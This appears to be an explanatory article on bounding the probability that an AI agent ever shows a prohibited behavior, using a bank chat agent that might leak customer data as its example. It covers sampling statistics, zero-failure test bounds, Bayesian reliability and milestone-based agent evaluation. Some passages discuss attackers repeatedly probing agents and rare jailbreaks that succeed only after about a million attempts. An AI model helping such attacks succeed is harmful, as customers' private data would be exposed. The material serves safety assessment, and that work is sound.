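# Evidence a Model Vendor Can Give That a Behavior Will Never Occur

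## What a buyer asks for when asking for "never"

A contract for an AI model, or for an agent built on one, describes what the system does. (An agent is a system in which a model calls tools and takes actions as well as writing text.) Many buyers also want assurance that some output or action, the *prohibited behavior*, will never occur, and vendors often reply that it never will. Such a claim includes no number, time period or conditions. Vendors back it with test records, reports from people hired to attack the system, mathematical proofs, restrictions in the surrounding software, warranties and insurance. Each of these supports a different claim, usually a narrower one than the buyer heard.

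Suppose a bank wants an agent to answer its customers' chat messages about payments, cards and loans. The agent will read account records through the bank's internal tools and handle 10 million conversations a year. The bank can tolerate an agent that is sometimes slow or unhelpful. Its one absolute requirement is that the agent never disclose one customer's account data to another.

### Why the probability is rarely zero

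Large language models write text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Software called the decoder then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token keeps some probability, however low its score. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps. At $T=1$, looking up the order has probability 0.637 and denying the request has probability 0.019. Halving the temperature lowers the probability of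 denial to 0.001, which is still not zero.

Vendors can choose a decoder that gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and both discard the rest. Greedy decoding always takes the single most probable token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives another rule that assigns zero to low-scoring tokens. So a deployed model can't necessarily output every possible sequence of tokens.

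But the bank needs to rule out certain meanings, and these rules only cut off individual tokens. A sentence that leaks a balance can start with "Your", "The" or "Sure", which are all probable words. Nor can anyone check every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of only 20 tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. This is why *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the probability of a harmful output as something that researchers can bound but cannot, in general, compute exactly.

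Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but not the variety of inputs. Customers type millions of different messages, and an agent that always leaks on one in a million of them has a failure rate of one in a million. The same message can also produce different responses on different days, because the retrieved records, the tool results and the way a server batches requests all vary. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports an average failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero for Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, run repeatedly on prompts from a safety benchmark.

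*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without any trick wording. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one greedy answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. After 10,000 sampled answers to each, 74.0% had received at least one. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These percentages may not hold for a bank's agent, which faces different requests and probably runs on a stronger model, but they show that one refusal is weak evidence about the next 10,000 answers. Even for the requests that Olmo handled safely all 10,000 times, the experiment can't distinguish a true probability of zero from a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply.

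### How small the probability has to be

Write $p$ for the failure rate, the probability that one use produces the prohibited behavior, and $N$ for the exposure, the number of uses over which the claim must hold. One conversation passes without a failure with probability $1-p$. If conversations are independent, all $N$ pass with probability $(1-p)^N$, and so

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^N \approx Np \quad \text{when } Np \text{ is small.}$$

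The approximation comes from expanding $(1-p)^N = 1 - Np + \tfrac{N(N-1)}{2}p^2 - \dots$ and dropping everything after the second term. The product $Np$ is also the expected number of failures, which is close to the probability of at least one failure only when $Np$ is small. Angell and colleagues give the case of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of failures is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have two or three and others have none.

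The bank now has to state how much risk it will tolerate, which it avoided by asking for "never". Suppose it accepts at most a 1% chance of any disclosure in a year. Solving $1-(1-p)^{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.01$ gives a maximum disclosure rate of $p \approx 1.005 \times 10^{-9}$, or about one conversation in a billion.

| Failure rate per conversation | Expected disclosures a year | Chance of at least one |
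|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1.0% |

A rate of one in a million means about ten leaks a year, though it would look excellent on most test reports. The bank's target is also hard to check directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ as too small to measure by plain sampling, and the target is at the low end of that range. Confirming it with 95% confidence would take about three billion test conversations without a leak.

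The chance of at least one failure cannot exceed $Np$, even if conversations are correlated. Correlated failures cluster, so more years pass without any, but the bad years have more of them. Assuming independence does more harm when a vendor estimates $p$ from tests than it does here, and Broadwater warns that uncertainty estimates that rely on this assumption may be optimistic.

The chance of a disclosure depends on whose conversations are counted and over how long. Over a five-year contract, the bank has 50 million conversations, and its 1% risk becomes nearly 5%. A vendor that sells the same agent to 100 such banks faces a billion conversations a year. Even if the agent meets the one-in-a-billion target, there is a 63% chance that at least one of those banks has a disclosure within the year. Each bank's own risk for the year is still 1%, but a vendor that promises "never" to all of them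 should expect to break that promise to at least one before long.

### The parts of a claim that someone can test

Aviation regulators faced the same problem decades ago and turned "never" into a defined term. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures of airplane systems to be "extremely improbable". *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on meeting that rule, defines the phrase to mean that the failure is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. The corresponding average probability is on the order of $10^{-9}$ or less per flight hour. (The bank's figure is the same only by coincidence, because it is per conversation.) The finding applies to an airplane built to the approved design and flown and maintained by approved procedures. The FAA also considers a calculation alone generally insufficient, because the analysis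 is itself uncertain.

Engineers who write assurance arguments for safety-critical systems have a general form for this. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a definition on which a claim is a true-or-false statement that limits the values of some property and also limits the uncertainty about whether the values stay inside. They treat such a claim as conditional on its stated assumptions. For the bank, a claim in that form might run:

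> Version 4.1 of the agent, with the prompts, tools and retrieval settings in Schedule A, makes a disclosure (Schedule B) in at most one in a billion conversations. This bound applies to conversations that resemble the bank's chat logs of the past year and excludes deliberate attacks. The claim covers 10 million conversations over twelve months. Two of the bank's compliance officers judge disputed cases. The vendor's evidence supports the bound at 95% confidence.

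A promise of "never" must specify the behavior and who judges it, the system and version, the inputs, the exposure, the tolerated failure rate and the confidence. If any of these is missing, the vendor can keep the promise without giving the bank what it wanted. The version matters because the agent's behavior depends on much more than the model. A new tool, a different retrieval rule or a model update gives the bank a system that the vendor has not tested. The inputs matter because a failure rate depends on the mix of messages. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

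The definition of the behavior deserves the most suspicion, since a vendor can improve its record by narrowing the definition without changing the agent. Suppose Schedule B defines a disclosure as showing one customer the account number, balance or transactions of another. A customer asks whether her neighbor is behind on his loan, and the agent replies, "I can't discuss Mr Smith's mortgage with you." The reply passes under that wording, and a grader might well score it as an exemplary refusal. But suppose Schedule B instead borrows from US financial-privacy rules. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1016.3 Definitions*, protected information includes balances, payment history and the fact that someone is or has been a customer. The same reply now fails, because it confirms that Mr Smith has a mortgage with the bank. If one conversation in 100,000 draws a reply like this,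 a year of logs could contain no failures under the narrow wording and about 100 under the broad one.

Broadwater measured how the failure rate changes with the definition of failure by scoring the same outputs under three definitions. When only harmful answers counted, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B produced 1,262 failures per 100,000 responses. Adding answers that hedged without clearly refusing raised the count to 1,715, and adding incoherent text raised it to 7,821. For Gemma 3N E4B, adding hedged answers raised the count from 5,361 to 19,504. Gemma failed 4.3, 11.4 and 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS under the three definitions, respectively. The grader was another language model working from a written rubric, and Broadwater cautions that the labels hold only for that grader and that wording.

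### A failure rate and confidence in it

The bank's claim contains three figures that are easy to mix up. One in a billion is the failure rate, a property of the agent in a given use. The 1% is the chance of at least one disclosure in a year, which follows from the failure rate and the exposure. The 95% is the confidence level of the method used to compute the bound. A vendor that uses this method gets a true bound at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that 95% of conversations are safe, or that the agent has a 5% chance of leaking.

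More testing can tighten the bound or raise the confidence, but it doesn't change how often the agent leaks. The bank needs both a low enough bound and high enough confidence. A vendor with 99% confidence in a rate below one in a million has good evidence, but for a bound a thousand times too high. Another vendor might claim a rate below one in a billion, which is what the bank needs, but with only 50% confidence. When a vendor says "we are 99% sure it's safe", the bank can't tell which of the three figures it has been given.

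*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* reports that for well-trained models, the standard sampling method typically gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of harm. A run of clean samples is therefore compatible with "never" and with every other rate up to the upper bound, so the upper bound is the figure a buyer can use.

### Ordinary use and hostile use

Excluding deliberate attacks narrows the bank's draft claim considerably. In ordinary use, customers ask about their own affairs, and last year's logs are a fair guide to next year's messages. But an attacker picks the messages most likely to work, watches the replies and tries again. The FAA's guidance similarly includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes among external events, but not sabotage.

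A few attackers can push the risk past what the bank will tolerate. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, the bank sees 100 attacks a year. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one disclosure is about 9.5%, nearly ten times the bank's limit, even if the agent never fails an honest customer. Tests can miss attacks that rarely succeed. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes an attack technique that looks ineffective over thousands of attempts in an evaluation and then works after about a million in real use. At a success rate of one in a million, 5,000 test attempts would have about a 0.5% chance of producing even one success.

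Hostile use has no stable mix of inputs over which to measure a rate. Someone who finds a message that works will send it again and may publish it, so a success rate measured in March can be wrong by April. Claims about attackers therefore usually specify a level of effort (the number of people, the hours they spend, and their access to the system) instead of a rate.

### Four promises that pass for "never"

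A vendor that says "never" to the bank may have any of four things in mind.

"Never" may mean that the system's design makes it impossible for the model to disclose another customer's data. If the software around the model fetches only the logged-in customer's records, the model cannot reveal anyone else's from that source, whatever its token probabilities. Such a claim covers both hostile and ordinary use, provided that the software has no faults and the data cannot reach the model another way.

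The vendor may instead mean that disclosures are rarer than a stated rate in ordinary use. This is the statistical claim in the bank's draft, and its reliability depends on how closely the test inputs resemble the real ones.

A vendor may also mean that attackers spent a stated amount of effort looking for a disclosure and did not find one. This claim covers only a past search, so it can be true even if the agent leaks the following week. It also doesn't give the bank a value of $p$ to put into the formula.

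The last possibility is that the vendor or an insurer will pay if a disclosure happens. A vendor can offer this while expecting failures, as long as the price covers the payouts.

Sales material tends to blur the four, so it helps the bank to ask what would follow from one confirmed disclosure next year. A vendor that promised impossibility would have to admit that the claim was false. If the vendor promised a rate of one in a billion, a leak that year had at most a 1% chance of happening, so the bank would be right to stop believing the figure, even though the vendor could say that a single leak proves nothing. The report on the attackers' search would still be accurate, though of less interest. If the vendor promised compensation, the bank would file a claim, but the other customer's data would still have been disclosed.

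## What a test record with no failures shows

Vendors usually support a claim of a low failure rate with a clean record, a series of tests in which they observed no failures. Suppose the bank's vendor has run 300,000 test conversations and found no disclosure. The vendor can use one line of algebra to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from that record.

### The rule of three

Assume for now that every test has the same failure rate $p$, that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that the grader catches every failure. A clean record of $n$ tests then has probability $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a small probability $\alpha$:

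$$(1-p)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-\alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{n}$$

The approximation comes from taking logarithms of both sides, because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $-\ln\alpha$ is 2.996, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$. The same two multipliers appear in a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table in order to criticize it.

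Some assessors get a slightly higher figure from the same record. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* divides $\alpha$ equally between an upper and a lower bound, which makes the 95% upper bound about $3.7/n$. Either convention is legitimate, but the bank should know which one the assessor used.

The vendor's 300,000 conversations without a disclosure give an upper bound on the disclosure rate of $3/300{,}000$, or one in 100,000. At 10 million conversations a year, that still allows about 100 disclosures annually.

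| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% | Clean tests needed at 99% | Disclosures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 0.1 |
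| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 0.01 |

The bank's target is in the last row. Three billion conversations equal 300 years of the bank's traffic, and simulating them at one cent each would cost $30 million. Public benchmarks are far smaller. Kaur calculates that a clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, puts an upper bound of one in 174 on the failure rate. At the bank's volume, that would allow about 57,000 failures a year.

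An agent that leaks in one conversation in 10,000 has practically no chance of passing 300,000 tests without a leak. One that leaks once in a million conversations would pass 74% of the time, and one that meets the bank's target of one in a billion would pass 99.97% of the time. If the bank is trying to tell which of the last two it has, a clean record lowers the odds that it has the worse one by only about a quarter. A single disclosure would multiply those odds by about 740.

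This imbalance occurs only with rare failures. Kaur compares a given failure rate with half that rate and finds that, with 520 prompts, a clean run is stronger evidence for the lower rate than one observed failure is for the higher rate when the given rate is above about one in 750. Below that, the single failure is stronger evidence. Benchmarks can therefore be informative about behavior that occurs in 1% of responses but are nearly useless for behavior as rare as the bank has in mind.

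### When the tests did find a failure

The same reasoning works when the testers saw $x$ failures. The upper bound becomes the highest rate at which $x$ or fewer failures would still have probability $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k} = \alpha$$

With $x=0$ this reduces to the formula for a clean record. A matching equation for $x$ or more failures gives a lower bound. The two bounds, each computed with $\alpha/2$, form the Clopper-Pearson interval. The interval is exact in that it needs no approximation for small numbers.

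Suppose one of the vendor's 300,000 conversations had included a disclosure. The one-sided upper bound would rise from 100 disclosures a year to about 158. The two-sided 95% interval would run from 0.8 to 186 a year, and its lower end would be more than 80 times the rate the bank can accept. A single failure therefore raises the upper bound modestly but almost rules out the bank's target rate, which gives the vendor a strong incentive to explain the failure away.

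### Why testing alone stops short of one in a billion

Software engineers met this problem in aircraft and nuclear plants long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a clean run. They measured the run in hours, but conversations work equally well. Let $\lambda$ be the unknown failure rate and $t_0$ the length of the clean run. An observer who starts with every rate equally plausible ends up with a belief proportional to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of surviving a further period $t$ over that belief gives

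$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t=t_0$ the answer is one half. A system that has run cleanly for some period has even odds of surviving as long again. For the bank, 300,000 clean tests give even odds that the next 300,000 conversations are clean, and only a 2.9% chance that the whole year is. To reach a 99% chance of a clean year, the observer would need 990 million clean tests. (This is less than three billion because it asks for a good chance of a clean year, averaged over all the possible rates, and not for 95% confidence that the rate itself meets the target.)

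Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who wants assurance of very high reliability from a feasible amount of testing must start with strong beliefs. In one of their examples, an assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe that the system meets this target before the test begins.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for even one failure is 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

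They also examined whether a vendor can establish reliability by fixing each bug found in testing and extrapolating the improvement. One experimental program had a failure probability of 0.98 per input after its first bug fix and 0.00077 after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Rarer bugs take longer to appear, and removing them improves reliability less.

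Calendar time is a smaller obstacle for a chat agent than for a flight computer. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and can be tested quickly. Their expected test time falls to 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because few real-time systems are like that, but the bank's agent is. It handles about 19 conversations a minute, and a vendor can simulate thousands in parallel.

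A large vendor might be able to run three billion simulated conversations, but it would also have to judge them. A grader that wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000 would send 30,000 to human reviewers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the same point about conventional software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 20 years after drafting their original paper. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible, so doubt had shifted to whether testers could trust their equipment and their method of judging correctness.

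### Whether the statistics apply to software at all

That 2011 paper also describes how some practitioners had used the original argument to call for dropping probabilities for design faults, while others had cited the impossibility of demonstrating $10^{-9}$ as a reason to keep certifying aircraft software by the quality of its development, without a numerical estimate. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both positions because the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They also denied having set a universal limit of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, which some later authors had attributed to them. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone will fund.

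Daniels and Tudor dispute the assumption behind this reasoning, that each run has the same probability of failure. In one of their examples, a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run passes 65,535 tests and then is certain to fail. In another, a program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure before failing on 29 February 2020. They prefer to rely on mathematical verification of the code, and they point out that in nearly 30 years no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to implement its requirements.

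*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* defends the statistics under stated conditions. It compares a program to an urn of black and white balls, where each run draws a random input and the ball's color shows whether the run succeeded or failed. The comparison holds if every run starts from the same initial state and the observer always reports the color correctly. An agent that begins each conversation with an empty memory comes closer to this than most programs do. Random sampling of tokens doesn't invalidate the comparison, since it is part of the draw. But if the agent keeps notes about customers between conversations, its behavior may depend on what it stored earlier. And if it leaks only on the weekend when the bank migrates its accounts, tests run before that weekend will not reveal the leak, however many there are.

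The criticism is sound, but it doesn't help a vendor with a clean record, because nearly every violated assumption that Daniels and Tudor list makes the bound too optimistic. A buyer can therefore treat $3/n$ as the best case the evidence can support. Even if every assumption holds, 300,000 tests without a failure are consistent with 100 disclosures a year.

### Believing that the fault may be absent

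The even-odds formula assumes an observer who gives no weight to the possibility that the failure rate is exactly zero. Some software does lack a particular fault, and an assessor with grounds for thinking so can assign that possibility some probability before testing, and so justifiably claim more from the same tests. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, so a program can be perfect in one use and faulty in another.

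Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, show why this matters over long periods. Write $\pi$ for the probability that the software is free of the fault and $q$ for its failure rate if it isn't. The chance of surviving $T$ uses is

$$P(\text{no failure in } T) = \pi + (1-\pi)(1-q)^T$$

The chance of survival never falls below $\pi$, however large $T$ becomes. Without the first term, it would approach zero as $T$ grows, for any positive failure rate.

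A clean record of $n$ tests then raises the probability of fault-freeness by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{fault-free} \mid \text{clean record}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-q)^n}$$

Suppose the bank's assessor is 90% sure, before seeing any tests, that the agent has no fault that could cause a disclosure. How much the 300,000 clean tests should raise that confidence depends almost entirely on how often a faulty agent would leak.

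| If faulty, the agent leaks once in | Chance that it passes 300,000 tests | Belief that it is fault-free, after the tests | Chance of a disclosure in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 99.5% | 0.55% |
| 1 million | 74% | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| 10 million | 97% | 90.3% | 6.2% |
| 1 billion | 99.97% | 90.0% | 0.1% |

In the top row, the chance of a disclosure is below the bank's 1% limit. A fault that leaks once in 100,000 conversations would probably have appeared in testing, so its absence from the record is evidence that it doesn't exist. But a fault that leaks once in 10 million would almost certainly not have appeared, so belief barely moves from 90%. The bottom row is also safe, because the fault, though it may well exist, is too rare to matter within a year.

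*Conservative Bayesian inference* prevents the vendor from choosing the top row, as it will be tempted to do. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "90% fault-free", and leaves the rest unspecified. The method considers every complete set of beliefs consistent with that statement and gives the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution. The bank's case is a simple instance of it, which Strigini and Povyakalo worked out in 2013.

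For the bank, the worst failure rate is about one in 2.75 million. Failures at that rate would probably not appear in the tests but would probably cause a disclosure within the year. In this worst case, 300,000 clean tests lower the chance of a disclosure only from 10% to 8.8%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 34 million clean tests. An observer who starts with no opinion would need 990 million, and most of that difference comes from the 90% assumed at the start.

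If the assessor using this method has stated only a 90% chance that the agent is fault-free, one failed test reduces the guaranteed chance of a year without failures to zero. The failure shows that the agent has a fault, and the assessor never ruled out that a faulty agent might fail constantly. Salako and Muhammad show that a useful result after a failure requires further beliefs about how bad a faulty system could be.

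Even when an assessor supplies such beliefs, a conservative analysis requires more clean runs. In one of their examples, the goal is a 99% probability that the next 46 runs succeed. An assessor who treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start needs 4,602 clean runs, whereas conservative versions of the same belief require between about 39,000 and 47,000.

The bank should therefore ask where the 90% came from. Bertolino and Strigini think that such a figure is plausible when a program does something very simple and its developers have checked it thoroughly, or when a proof rules out one specific kind of failure. A large language model meets neither condition. The figure would be much more plausible for a short piece of code that fetches only the logged-in customer's records.

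A vendor may point to its track record instead. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula by which an assessor who knows only that all $n$ past projects succeeded should put the chance that the next one succeeds at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If all eight of a vendor's past agents were fault-free, the chance that the next one is too would be 90%. But the vendor would have to know that those eight were fault-free, not just that nobody had yet caught them leaking.

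### Repeated and related tests

A set of 300,000 test conversations may include far fewer independent tests. Vendors often write a few thousand templates and generate variations by changing names, amounts or phrasing. If the agent handles one variation correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so each extra variation adds less evidence than an independent test would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, which Kaur applies to AI benchmarks:

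$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tests in each related group and $\rho$ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the vendor made 25 variations of each of 12,000 templates. With $\rho=0.1$, the 300,000 tests are equivalent to about 88,000 independent ones, and the bank's bound rises from 100 disclosures a year to 340. If all 25 variations always succeed or fail together, the tests are equivalent to only 12,000 independent ones and the bound is 2,500 a year. Kaur cautions that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the zero-failure formula is a rough approximation, and recommends publishing the exact bound on the raw count alongside one from a model that includes the correlation. The assessor can't estimate $\rho$ from a record with no failures, and so has to take it from other tests or assume a cautious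 value.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates started near zero when testers drew only a few answers per prompt, and settled only after a moderate number. Repeating a prompt is therefore the right way to find out whether one common question is safe. But a new prompt improves an estimate of the average failure rate over all the bank's conversations more than another answer to an old prompt does.

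Published figures often leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur examines the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts. Treating the prompts as 328 independent tests gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. A reader can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is the one a user would experience.

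Failures can also cluster in time, for instance when a corrupted record or an overloaded server affects a run of consecutive conversations. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which $\lambda$ is the probability that a failure comes straight after another failure. For small failure rates, their formula makes the 95% bound approximately

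$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-\lambda)}$$

If nine in ten failures are immediately followed by another, the bank's bound is ten times higher, about 1,000 disclosures a year. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the agent either fails throughout or not at all, and the whole record counts as a single test. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can end up with even less after a longer run of tests without failures. A good but imperfect agent whose failures are independent becomes less likely to keep a clean record as tests accumulate, while a worse agent whose failures cluster has nearly the same chance of a clean record at any length. After enough clean tests, the record therefore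 fits the worse agent better.

### Failures that the grader misses

If the grader detects a fraction $d$ of the disclosures that occur, each test has probability $pd$ of producing a failure that anyone sees. Replacing $p$ by $pd$ in the original equation gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

If the grader detects 90% of failures, 300,000 tests are equivalent to 270,000, and the bank's bound rises from 100 disclosures a year to 111. At 50% detection, the bound is 200. Related tests also raise the bound, and the two effects multiply, so a grader with 90% detection and the 25-variation test set above would together give a bound of about 380 a year.

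Dividing by $d$ is reasonably safe if the grader misses failures at random, but riskier if it can't detect one kind of failure. A program that searches for account numbers will never flag the agent confirming that Mr Smith has a mortgage. Its detection rate for that kind of disclosure is zero, so a clean record sets no limit on how often it happens, whatever the average $d$.

The vendor can measure $d$ by planting known disclosures among the test conversations. If the grader catches 30 out of 30, the zero-failure formula puts its miss rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Combining that with a 95% bound on the agent leaves at least 90% confidence in the final figure. The planted cases have to include subtle disclosures, because catching 30 pasted bank statements is little evidence that the grader would catch less obvious ones. Human reviewers who read only the conversations the grader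 flagged can remove failures from the count but can't add any, so someone should also read a random sample of the conversations it passed.

### Stopping at a good moment, and fixing failures

The bounds so far assume that the vendor decided how many tests to run before seeing any results. Suppose it wants to show a rate below one in 100,000 and stops as soon as its results support that claim. It runs 300,000 tests and stops if there are no disclosures. If there is one, it continues to 474,000 tests, where a total of one disclosure gives the same bound. If there are two by then, it continues to 630,000, where a total of two gives that bound. Each calculation is correct at 95% confidence on its own. But an agent that leaks at exactly one in 100,000 has a 9.4% chance of passing at one of the three points, so the vendor's confidence is below 91%.

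Discarding bad runs does more damage. If a vendor tests ten versions of the agent, each with the same leak rate, on 300,000 conversations apiece, there is a 40% chance that at least one version shows no leaks. The vendor can then ship that version with a record of no failures, without falsifying anything. To allow for ten attempts, the assessor can divide $\alpha$ by ten, which raises the bank's bound from 100 disclosures a year to about 177. This works only if the vendor reports every attempt. Kaur recommends that evaluators register their sampling plan and decision criteria in advance.

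Vendors also fix the failures they find, and may keep counting the tests from before the fix. Suppose the agent disclosed information in conversation 200,000, the vendor changed the instructions in the agent's prompt, and the next 100,000 conversations were clean. The vendor could truthfully report 300,000 tests and no unresolved failures, but that wouldn't support a bound of 100 disclosures a year. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change unless the vendor can justify keeping the old data. That would leave 100,000 clean tests and a bound of 300 disclosures a year.

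Restarting the count after a failure is not always the strictest rule. Salako and Muhammad describe a 1997 argument by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the old tests, count the failure and assume that the fix achieved nothing. This is true when the failure comes early. If the agent leaked in conversation 1,000 and then ran cleanly to 300,000, restarting gives a bound of 100 disclosures a year, while counting the failure gives 158. When the failure comes late, as in the previous example, restarting is more conservative, with a bound of 300 compared with 158. The bank can ask for both figures and use the higher one.

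Counting the failure allows for the possibility that the fix did nothing, but not that it made the agent worse, and more calculation can't correct this. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix from testing is to run the changed software for a long time without seeing a failure.

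## From tests of single steps to claims about long agent tasks

An agent often has to take several steps in a row before it does anything prohibited, and a vendor can test each step separately. Suppose the bank's agent can disclose another customer's data only by taking four steps: agreeing to help with someone else's account, finding that person's customer number, getting the records tool to release the record despite an ownership warning, and copying the data into its reply. If the agent takes each step once in 100 opportunities, and the steps are independent, it takes all four about once in 100 million. Tests of whole conversations would almost never catch this, but 300 tests of any one step would have a 95% chance of showing that the agent sometimes takes it.

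### Starting a test partway through

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe the *milestone method*, which Phuong and colleagues had introduced earlier that year to estimate how likely an agent is to complete a dangerous task. The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For each milestone, the evaluator places the agent in a prepared state, as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and runs it several times from there. That state can come from a solution written by a person or from a run in which the agent got that far by itself. The chance of completing the task in one pass is then a product:

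$$P(\text{all } k \text{ milestones}) = P(M_1)\times P(M_2\mid M_1)\times\dots\times P(M_k\mid M_{k-1})$$

Testing by steps also covers parts of a task that whole runs may never reach. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash looked poor at reusing information from earlier in a task, but it had mostly failed before it had any to reuse. Similarly, a bank that sees only whole conversations can't tell whether the agent would refuse to copy another customer's data into a reply, or whether no test ever gave it the data.

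For the bank, the agent passing a milestone is the bad outcome, so a clean record here means the agent failed every attempt at every milestone.

### What a failed attempt erases

A deployed agent that fails a step can usually try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a clean record implies when the agent has many attempts. Its model has $k$ milestones, a budget of $B$ attempts, and a rule for what a failed attempt erases. Each attempt is one try at one milestone, not a whole run.

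With *full reset*, any failure sends the agent back to the start. With *full retention*, a failure costs only the attempt, and the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. If each milestone has the same small probability $p$ of being passed on one attempt, the chance of completing the task within the budget is approximately

$$Bp^k \ \text{ with full reset,} \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \ \text{ with full retention.}$$

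The reset formula requires $Bp^k$ to be small, and the retention formula requires $Bp$ to be small.

With full reset, the agent needs $k$ passes in a row. The run can start at almost any of the $B$ attempts, and each possible run has probability $p^k$. With full retention, any number of failures can fall between the passes. There are about $B^k/k!$ ways to choose $k$ of the $B$ attempts, and the attempts in each choice all pass with probability $p^k$.

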